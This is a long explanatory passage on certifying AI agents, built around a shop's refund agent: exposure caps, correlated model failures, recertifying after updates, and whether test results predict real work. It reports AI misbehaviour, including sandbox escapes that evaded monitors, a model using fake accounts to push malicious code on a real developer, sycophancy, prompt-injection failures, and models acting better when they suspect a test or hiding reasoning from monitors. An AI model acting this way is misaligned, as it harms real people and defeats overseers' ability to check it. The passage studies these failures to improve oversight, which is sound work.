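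Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it and whenever the tester stops. This avoids passing an agent just because the manager kept waiting for a good run. The method gave tighter bounds than simpler methods on records of real sessions with coding agents.

### Limiting how much one certificate can expose

The most direct remedy is to cap how much work each tier allows. The United States already caps sales of cars that don't meet every safety standard, for example because they have no steering wheel. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 of them a year. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* reports that in July 2026 Zoox, a robotaxi company, received the first such exemption for a passenger vehicle with no manual controls, on condition that it keeps reporting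 data.

A cap on vehicles works because a car can drive only so many miles in a day. A cap on copies of software would be much less effective, since ten fast copies may process more claims than 1,000 slow ones. For the refund agent, the supplier should limit the number of claims or the total amount paid.

The size of the cap can follow from the evidence. Suppose the supplier can bear 30 bad refunds at each stage. With *n* clean cases so far, the formula allows 30*n*/3, or 10*n*, new claims before the next review. Starting from 1,000 clean test cases, and assuming that no failures turn up, the caps would be:

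| Stage | If people check every claim | If people check 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 110,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 1,210,000 | 22,500 |

The agent can handle a million claims by the third stage if every claim is checked, but not until the thirteenth if only 5% are, because only checked claims count as evidence. However, full checking requires 120,000 checks in the first two stages. At three minutes each, these would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, which a large supplier could staff but a single shop could not. A failure along the way also tightens the caps, because one failure in 1,000 cases raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

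Medicine also uses staged release. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a post-approval study of a painkiller, planned to include 1,250 patients over about two years. If none had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, because some patients develop liver problems whatever they take. They therefore added patients on other treatments for comparison. A refund supplier could do the same by sending some claims to clerks and comparing the error rates. This would delay full release, so if the agent is better than the clerks, some customers would get worse decisions in the meantime.

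Mixing different models can reduce shared failure, though by less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If each model wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims, both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If two models each have a 20% chance of being fooled by a false claim, both will be fooled 4% of the time if their errors are independent, 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, the share of false claims that fooled both models fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method it rose slightly.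 A second company's model is therefore a weak check on the first unless the second is also accurate.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. They all failed on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

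The best evidence in favour of mixing comes from software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 69 versions of a program that makes a missile-launch decision, taken from a 1986 experiment. The 48 versions that passed all 200 acceptance tests were run on a million new inputs and failed on an average of 387. That is well below the 15,000 failures that passing 200 tests cannot rule out, but the tests had detected none of these failures.

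The versions failed together far more than chance would predict, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. But when Ron and colleagues combined them in threes and took the majority answer, the average fell to 131 failures per million, and about two-thirds of the trios had none. Three independent programs that each failed 387 times per million would have a wrong majority less than once per million. Shared errors therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit of voting, but the remaining benefit was still useful.

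Choosing the mix carefully helps a little more. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models whose answers to unrelated questions differed most in structure. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. But voting requires running several models on every claim, and a weak model can outvote a strong one, as in the test of Colombian law. The supplier could instead send half the claims to each of two models. That would halve the loss if only one of them had a flaw, but each model would need its own test, and its record would grow half as fast.

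Finally, an examiner can limit each certificate to one setting, such as a single shop with its own instructions and customers. This handles differences between shops well, and a wrong certificate puts only one shop at risk. But a small shop with 2,000 claims a year would need six months to collect 1,000 checked cases. Issuing separate certificates also creates more chances for an agent to pass by luck. If 100 shops each tested an agent that just missed the standard, about five would pass anyway.

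Local certificates do not address a flaw in a model that all the shops use. Each of 1,000 shops might dismiss one odd refund while all of them were losing money to the same trick. Somebody has to compare records across shops. The supplier is the obvious candidate, but it may not want to publish what it finds. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* proposes that regulators audit how strongly failures are correlated across the models in use, much as financial regulators already watch for risks that many banks share.

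## Updates: what a certificate is worth after the system changes

Suppose a supplier puts the refund agent through 30,000 clean cases and then switches it to a newer model. The record from those cases is probably still informative, because the new agent will resemble the old one in many ways, but somebody has to decide how much of it to count.

### What can change

A new model version is the most obvious change to a configuration, but smaller changes can also alter what an agent does. Instructions are the easiest part to edit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model, states that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, with no change to the underlying model.

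An agent's memory can change without anyone editing it. If the refund agent keeps notes on customers, it may treat a claim differently in June than it would have in March. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that memories of a user sometimes worsened the effects of a model's flattery, though the company had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

New tools and permissions affect what people try to get from the agent. Once it can change a delivery address, fraudsters have a reason to ask it to, and a $200 refund limit tempts them more than a $50 one.

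The surrounding software can change which model does the work. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has stricter filters for cybersecurity and biology, and when they block a request, an older model answers it. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. A company that uses Fable for security work may therefore get answers from two models, and the update changed how often each one replies.

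The mix of cases can also change while the configuration stays the same. Suppose the refund agent gets 2% of parcel claims and 20% of damage claims wrong. If damage claims rise from a fifth of the total to half after Christmas, its overall error rate goes from 5.6% to 11%.

### How often the models change

Yearly tests suit police dogs because a dog that passes in January is still much the same dog in November. Leading AI models don't last nearly that long. Anthropic brought out six sets of models in less than six months of 2026, according to its system cards for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and its announcement of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2:

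| Date in 2026 | Opus models | Fable and Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 4.8 | |
| 9 June | | 5 |
| 24 July | 5 | |
| 1 September | | 5.1 |
| 22 September | 5.5 | |
| 9 November | | 5.2 |

In each column, the next version arrived after eight to twelve weeks. At that pace, a one-year certificate would span about five versions.

A version name doesn't reveal every change either. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within about a year of its launch, all under the same name. Quality can also drop after launch. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic published an account of quality problems in Claude Code, and that an OpenAI manager acknowledged that GPT-5.5 had been performing worse for some users. The shop's manager could watch for such changes with little effort by giving the agent the same fifty claims every morning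 and comparing its answers with earlier ones.

### How far behaviour shifts between versions

Some of the shifts are large. Anthropic has tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. Pogorelec reported in November that Mythos 5, released in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released five months later, did so in 3.1%. Neither figure is a rate to expect in ordinary work, because the sandbox was weak on purpose, but a certificate based on Mythos 5 would have been badly wrong about Mythos 5.2.

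That shift was an improvement, but a new version can also be less safe than the one before it. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety reports, compares three versions' scores on one of OpenAI's tests. The test measures resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a line of text on a receipt. GPT-5.2 scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between the last two. Mowshowitz thinks 99.8% is too high for a realistic test, so the failure rates against determined attackers are probably higher. Even so, a manager who had approved GPT-5.4 on this evidence had no reason to assume that GPT-5.5 would be as resistant.

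Many updates make a system better in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A refund agent with that weakness could pay a customer who writes that the manager has already approved the claim. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net scores were almost the same, so an examiner who looked only at those would miss that the newer model guessed more often.

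OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it later that month. The update is a good example of how a flawed change can get through testing. It had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

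The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. An examiner who approves changes one at a time could miss a problem like this, so the examiner has to test the combined version that people will use. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, but later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

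### Four rules for renewal

Suppose the refund agent gets five new models, three changes to its tools and 40 edits to its instructions in one year. A full retest of 1,000 claims, at three minutes each, takes 50 hours of the clerk's time.

| Rule | Retests in the year | Clerk's time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry after a year | 1 | 50 hours | New models work untested for months |
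| Retest on any change | 48 | 2,400 hours | The checking takes more than a full-time job |
| Retest on listed changes (models and tools) | 8 | 400 hours | A harmful edit to the instructions gets no test |
| Changes approved in advance | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | The plan may not foresee what an update alters |

Retesting after any change is in theory the safest rule, and the proposed autonomy certificates would work roughly this way. But it might discourage the shop from fixing a confusing instruction, because a ten-word edit would require 50 hours of retesting.

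A list of changes that require a retest is more practical, but somebody has to decide which changes belong on it. American rules for medical devices have long had this problem. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers have generally had to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time they want to modify a device significantly. This suits a device that changes every few years, but the National Law Review points out that AI software may need repeated adjustment by design.

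A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to review along with a device. If the agency accepts both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes and the methods for developing, validating and releasing them, and assess their likely impact. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA broadened the guidance from machine learning to AI in general but kept the kinds of changes it covers much the same as in the draft.

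The refund manager could write a plan of this kind on a page or two. It might allow the supplier to install a newer version of the same model if the instructions, tools and limits stay the same. Before the change, the new version would have to pass a test on prepared claims, with separate pass marks for fraudulent claims paid and honest claims refused. For the next two weeks it would handle at most 50 claims a day, the clerk would check every one, and the old version would stay ready to take over. The plan would not cover raising the refund limit, which would need a new authorization.

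Such a plan would also suit Doctronic if it tunes its prescription system to refer fewer patients to physicians. Utah could agree beforehand how far the company may reduce referrals and what it must test with each change.

The main benefit is that everyone agrees on the standard before they know the result or have grown attached to the new version. The difficulty is predicting what will change. A manufacturer that retrains a scan reader on more scans can do this fairly well, but a shop that receives a new general-purpose model can't, since even the developer may discover a new behavior only after release, as OpenAI did. A plan therefore needs some open-ended checks, such as letting experienced staff work with the new version for a day and taking it seriously when they say something seems wrong.

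The manager could combine these rules by approving routine model updates in advance, requiring a full retest for new tools, and letting the certificate expire after a year in case the mix of claims has changed.

### Certifying one use at a time

A full retest may be unnecessary if a change affects only part of the agent's work. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022), Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues propose that a certificate should list permitted pairs of uses and contexts, and that the certifier should keep revising the list as evidence comes in.

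The paper's example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection. Landing on a delivery robot would be dangerous. Suppose the drone loses its connection on one flight in 1,000 in the suburbs and one in 50 in the city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal. If one forced landing in 100 hits a robot, the risk of a collision is 1 in 100,000 per suburban flight and 1 in 5,000 per city flight. The certifier could permit the suburbs and refuse the city, or permit the city if the drone lands only on chosen roofs, where there are no robots.

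Testing has three stages. In the early phase, designers use a laboratory or simulation to establish what the system should do and where. In transitional testing, they try the system in the real world under close control and deliberately put it in situations where it is likely to fail. In confirmatory testing, the system does the work it is permitted to do, and designers reduce monitoring as they learn how it behaves. The system can go back to an earlier stage at any point. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the process as one that "terminates yet starts again", because the environment keeps changing.

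*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to permissions that grow and shrink. A drone might start with daylight flights over countryside, add towns or night flights after a good record, and lose some of these permissions if its performance gets worse. The paper calls for clear thresholds for each change, which would differ for every kind of work.

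For the refund agent, one pair might be lost parcels on domestic orders of up to $50. If the courier changes its tracking system, the manager can retest the lost-parcel pairs without retesting the damage claims. Retesting only the affected pairs saves a lot of work when a tool changes, but much less when the model changes, because a new model could affect every pair.

The drone is also an easier case because engineers can put the chance of a lost signal into a mathematical model and calculate the rest. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent will interpret an angry email, so the manager has to rely more on trials.

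Bakirtzis and colleagues compare their scheme to drug approval, in which regulators first allow a drug for narrow uses and then allow broader ones as studies accumulate. But a drug stays the same from one study to the next, while an AI agent may get a new model every ten weeks, so each new study would be partly about a different product.

### How much old evidence to count

AI companies and their outside testers already carry evidence over from one version to the next. Anthropic periodically publishes a broad risk report and assesses how each new model changes the latest report's conclusions. For models that don't advance the frontier, it may skip some of the most laborious tests because they are unlikely to change the result. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 for dangerous biological knowledge generally used an earlier snapshot that the company considered representative.

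METR also relies on evidence about earlier models, partly because it has little time. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, found that these alone could not establish the limit of the model's abilities, and relied partly on what it knew about earlier models. In September, it had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 and based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and on past trends. METR notes that its observations on Mythos 5.2 concern an early snapshot and date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

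These judgements may well be sound, but none of them puts a number on how much the old evidence counts. The manager can do so with the rule of three, under which *n* clean trials give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*. Suppose the old version had *m* clean trials, the new one has had *n*, and the manager counts each old trial as a fraction *w* of a new one. The bound becomes

***p* ≈ 3/(*n* + *wm*).**

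With 1,000 clean trials of the old version and 200 of the new one:

| Weight on old trials | Trials counted | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 700 | 0.43% |
| 100% | 1,200 | 0.25% |

Statisticians use a similar method, called a power prior, to borrow evidence from earlier studies. The weight of 30% is a judgement, and the bound of 0.6% depends on it. If the update completely changed how the agent handles refunds, the old trials no longer count as evidence and the bound is 1.5%. A new version that failed 1.2% of the time, twice the calculated bound, would still get 200 claims right in a row about 9% of the time. Before relying on the 0.6%, the manager should check that the shop could survive a failure rate of 1.5%. At 1,000 claims a day and $50 a claim, failures at that rate would cost at most $750 a day.

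The best evidence for choosing a weight is a record of earlier updates. If the shop measured the agent's error rate before and after five updates and it barely changed, 30% may be too cautious, but if it jumped around, even 10% may be too generous. The manager can also give the old and new versions the same past claims and see how often their decisions match, particularly on the difficult ones. The weight should be much higher after correcting a typing error in the instructions than after switching to a new model.

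The weight given to earlier trials can also differ by type of error. An agent's ability to read a receipt may carry over fairly well from one version to the next. The test results on prompt injection and the sandbox changed so much that a manager would have little reason to carry over any clean trials of that kind.

Old results need discounting only when the trials can't be repeated. If the trials were prepared claims with known answers, the shop can run the new version through the same test in an afternoon and count every result in full. Live conversations in which the agent asked the customer a question can't be repeated, because a new version might ask a different question and get a different answer.

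A large old record can also produce a low bound for an untested version. With 30,000 clean trials of the old version and a weight of 30%, the manager would count 9,000 trials, and the formula would give a bound of 0.03%, before the new version had handled a single claim. A sensible rule would cap the number of old trials that count, for example at twice the number of new ones.

The old record also counts for less with each further update. If the manager applies the 30% weight every time and each version gets 200 clean trials, the number of trials counted falls from 500 to 350 to 305 and settles at about 286, which gives a bound of roughly 1%. Keeping the bound at 0.3% would require about 700 new clean trials for each version. With five updates, that takes the clerk 175 hours a year, compared with 250 if nothing carried over.

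Failures should be treated differently from clean trials. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Similarly, if the old refund agent once paid a claim because of text hidden in a receipt, the manager should assume that the new one may do the same until it passes a test for that specific failure.

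### The cost of waiting

While an organisation tests a new version, it keeps using the old one, which may be worse. An organisation that kept Mythos 5 because it was already certified would have kept the model with the 39% result in the sandbox test. Old versions can also be slower and more expensive to run. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 produce output up to 30% faster than the versions they replaced, at a lower price.

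Suppose the old refund agent gets 2% of claims wrong. Nine updates in ten reduce this to 1.4%, and one in ten raises it to 10%. At 1,000 claims a day, a good update prevents six errors a day, so delaying it for a week of tests allows 42 errors it would have prevented. A bad update adds 80 errors a day, or 320 if the shop takes four days to notice. Averaged over many updates, always waiting for the test leads to about 38 avoidable errors per update, compared with about 32 for never waiting.

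The averages are close, but the losses are distributed very differently. A shop might accept 320 bad refunds once in ten updates because it can recover some of the money, but a clinic could hardly accept 320 bad prescriptions. The more serious or permanent the harm, the stronger the case for waiting, even if the new version is probably better.

The manager can avoid much of this choice by letting the old version decide every claim while the new one only drafts, as the agent could with damage claims. The update doesn't change errors that both versions make, so the clerk needs to examine only the claims on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 7,000 claims in a week, and the new version is right on 70 of those. It has then made 40 fewer errors than the old one, so if the old version got 140 claims wrong, the new one got 100 wrong. Examining the disagreements would take the clerk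 only about five hours.

Each update has to be compared with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. If the manager accepts any update no more than 0.2 percentage points worse than the last one, five updates could raise the error rate from 2% to 3% without any of them failing the test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biological risk tests, in which each model scores a little higher than the last and the company decides that the model has not yet crossed the next threshold. He agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants to know what score would have changed it.

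It also helps to keep an approved alternative ready. OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because the previous GPT-4o still worked. The shop may not always have that option, since suppliers retire old models. Gangwar (2026) also notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives have led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models. If the certified version becomes unavailable overnight, the manager needs either a second agent that has passed the same test or enough clerks to handle the claims by hand.

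## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour at work

Retesting the refund agent after every update is useful only if an agent that handles the test claims well also handles customers' claims well. It might not, because the test may cover only part of what the job requires, or the agent may recognise the test and behave better than it would with customers. Either problem can occur without the other, so an agent that takes every test claim for a real one can still lack an ability that nobody checked.

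### Abilities that an exam leaves out

An examiner of people can check a few abilities and assume the rest, as Utrecht's medical school does with its students. A language model can have a different combination of abilities because it learns largely from text, which includes many medical exam questions and much less about what a worried person forgets to mention when describing a headache.

In the Oxford-led study *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten written by doctors. The participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group,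 any source they liked. They also gave the same situations directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models had the medical knowledge, but users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right condition from a model's suggestions. Neither standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. All three models are old now, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with real users would show whether they do.

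For the refund agent, the equivalent mistake would be testing it on complete, tidy claim files. Many customers write something like "it came broken, sort it out", so the test needs messages like that. Some of the people answering the agent's questions should be real customers or staff who don't know what information the agent needs.

### From benchmark scores to paid work

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why their results at Epoch look worse than benchmark scores. Developers often design benchmarks to distinguish new models from old ones, not to compare them with human workers. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

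*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this by using work that professionals have already done. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

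In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, although models were already close to human performance on some shorter professional tasks. About 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and some had more than one problem. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The agents did well on some audio editing, logo design and report writing.

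Scores have risen quickly since then. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results for July, and Anthropic published the November score when it released Claude Fable 5.2:

| Date | Best reported agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The agents had different software and budgets, so better models may not account for all of the increase. In July, for example, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction. Still, anyone who judged today's agents by the 2025 result would be badly wrong.

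The gap has narrowed but is still large. Before its release, Fable 5.2 helped to solve two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It still fell short on more than half of the freelance projects. An employer could expect a person able to do that mathematics to notice that a file doesn't open, even if they were a poor animator.

Grading can also make a test too generous. 新智元 reports that AI graders tried by the Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fakes only by opening the model. The refund manager could easily make the same mistake by letting a second AI system mark the test from the agent's own summaries, so someone should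 check the receipts.

The index also leaves out work that requires talking to the client or belonging to a team. A refund agent talks to clients all day, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well it does that part of its job. But the manager knows what the job involves and can add the missing kinds of case to the test. Recognition is harder to deal with, because adding more claims may not help if the agent can recognise those as tests too.

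### How well models recognise tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 transcripts of models' conversations or work from 61 sources, including both tests and real use, and asked nine leading models to identify which were tests.

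The usual measure of how well a model tells tests from real use is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on newer transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes the model answers honestly, which researchers have not yet tested.

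The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked at what models consider without being asked. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

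The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model suspects a test during ordinary work. Its suspicion is good evidence of a test if it arises in 5% of real tasks, but very weak evidence if it arises in 90%. When Li and colleagues asked six models about real coding sessions, the models called them tests between 41% and 60% of the time, depending on which company's model had done the coding. Asking directly may have raised those figures, but they suggest that models often mistake real work for a test.

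### Why recognition weakens the evidence

Recognising a test is not deceptive in itself. A model that writes "this looks like a test" may be right, and saying so is more honest than hiding it. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, the model may flag a suspected test but should behave consistently whether or not it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test, and its results would still be good evidence of how it behaves at work.

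An agent that recognises a test may behave well for either of two reasons. It may refuse false claims whoever is watching, or it may refuse them only when it suspects a test. The manager can't tell from a pass which kind of agent the shop has, and more test claims of the same kind won't help.

The size of the error depends on how far recognition changes behaviour and how often the agent also suspects a test at work. Let *r* be the share of test claims that the agent takes for tests, *s* the share of real claims it takes for tests, and *k* its failure rate on claims it takes for tests divided by its failure rate on other claims. If the claims are otherwise alike,

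real failure rate = test failure rate × [1 − *s*(1 − *k*)] ÷ [1 − *r*(1 − *k*)].

Say the agent fails 0.5% of test claims, recognises 90% of them, and fails a fifth as often when it suspects a test:

| Real claims the agent takes for tests | Failure rate at work |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% |

In the first case, the shop makes more than three times as many errors as the test predicts. In the last case, the prediction is accurate even though the agent recognises nearly every test, because at work it is just as likely to suspect a test.

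The figure of one-fifth comes from a small experiment that peralice reports in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). Researchers gave each model an artificial task where it could take an illegitimate shortcut, then added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

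The result is tentative, as it comes from a couple of days' work on one task, which peralice chose because it had been the most informative in an earlier experiment. Telling a model it is being tested is also different from letting it work this out. But if the result holds more widely, two successive versions of a model, released about ten weeks apart, would need very different allowances for the same test score.

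### When a model takes real people for part of a test

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, as was standard in these tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

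AISI later recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worst in that model.

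In a case like this, *k* is above 1 and the test may overstate how often the model misbehaves at work. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. That is sensible, since a model that mistakes real people for simulations in a test could do the same at work.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators tested them on the incident. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The same doubt applies to the sandbox test, where Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5. Training may well have caused most of that improvement, but a low score cannot show how much came from the model recognizing the test.

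### Dogs, residents and being watched

A dog can respond to the cues of a test without knowing what a test is. Some bomb dogs had apparently learned the smell of the pens their trainers used, and others follow signals from their handlers. Examiners can deal with much of this by removing the cue, for example with a double-blind search, since the dog won't infer from its surroundings that it is being tested.

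Medical residents know when senior doctors are watching, and it changes how they behave. The interns, for example, spoke less when the attending physician joined the round. Hospitals can accept this because keeping up a false impression is tiring, and few people could do it for years in front of nurses and patients as well as examiners.

A language model can resemble either the trainee or the animal. It may reason explicitly about the test, as a resident would, or it may respond to some regularity in the wording without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal activity. So a model's written reasoning may contain nothing about tests even though its internal activity contains information that distinguishes them from real use and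 could influence its behaviour.

Long observation also works less well on a model than on a resident, because a model doesn't get tired of behaving carefully. But examiners can give a thousand fresh copies of a model the same claim, tell half of them that it is a test, and compare the results. They can't do this with a resident, who would remember seeing the same patient before.

### Is behaviour enough?

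Some people would argue that none of this justifies looking inside the agent, since hospitals appoint surgeons on their behaviour alone. If the agent handles a large and varied sample of claims correctly, the manager knows what matters. On this view, the difficulties with tests are reasons to improve them.

The other side replies that a surgeon is less opaque than this suggests. Examiners have the same kind of mind as the surgeon, with much the same fears and fatigue, and they can draw on centuries of experience with how people go wrong. When a surgeon behaves well for five years, examiners have a fair idea of the possible reasons, most of which will still apply next year. A model's good conduct, by contrast, may have a cause that nobody has thought of. It might refuse false claims because they are false, or because they resemble claims it was rewarded for refusing in training, and its behaviour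 could look the same in either case until fraudsters change their methods.

A test that included the new kind of fraud would tell the two agents apart, and wider sampling of this sort deals with most causes of a difference between test and work. Examiners can vary the receipts, the amounts and the customers, but they can't change the fact that the agent is being tested, which it may suspect. Records from real work fill much of that gap, because they show the behaviour the test was meant to predict, whatever the agent suspects. They don't fill it for rare situations with very high stakes, such as an agent's first chance to empty the shop's account, where waiting to see what the agent does could mean losing the money.

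So the case for internal evidence is weak for agents that handle $50 refunds and much stronger for agents that could cause a disaster, though even then it depends on whether the tools work.

The reasoning that many models write before they act has been the easiest internal evidence to obtain, but it is becoming less informative. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

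Watching only the agent's actions has limits too. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, a monitor checked what Mythos 5.2 did but not what it wrote. The model escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for this test. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

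### What interpretability can contribute now

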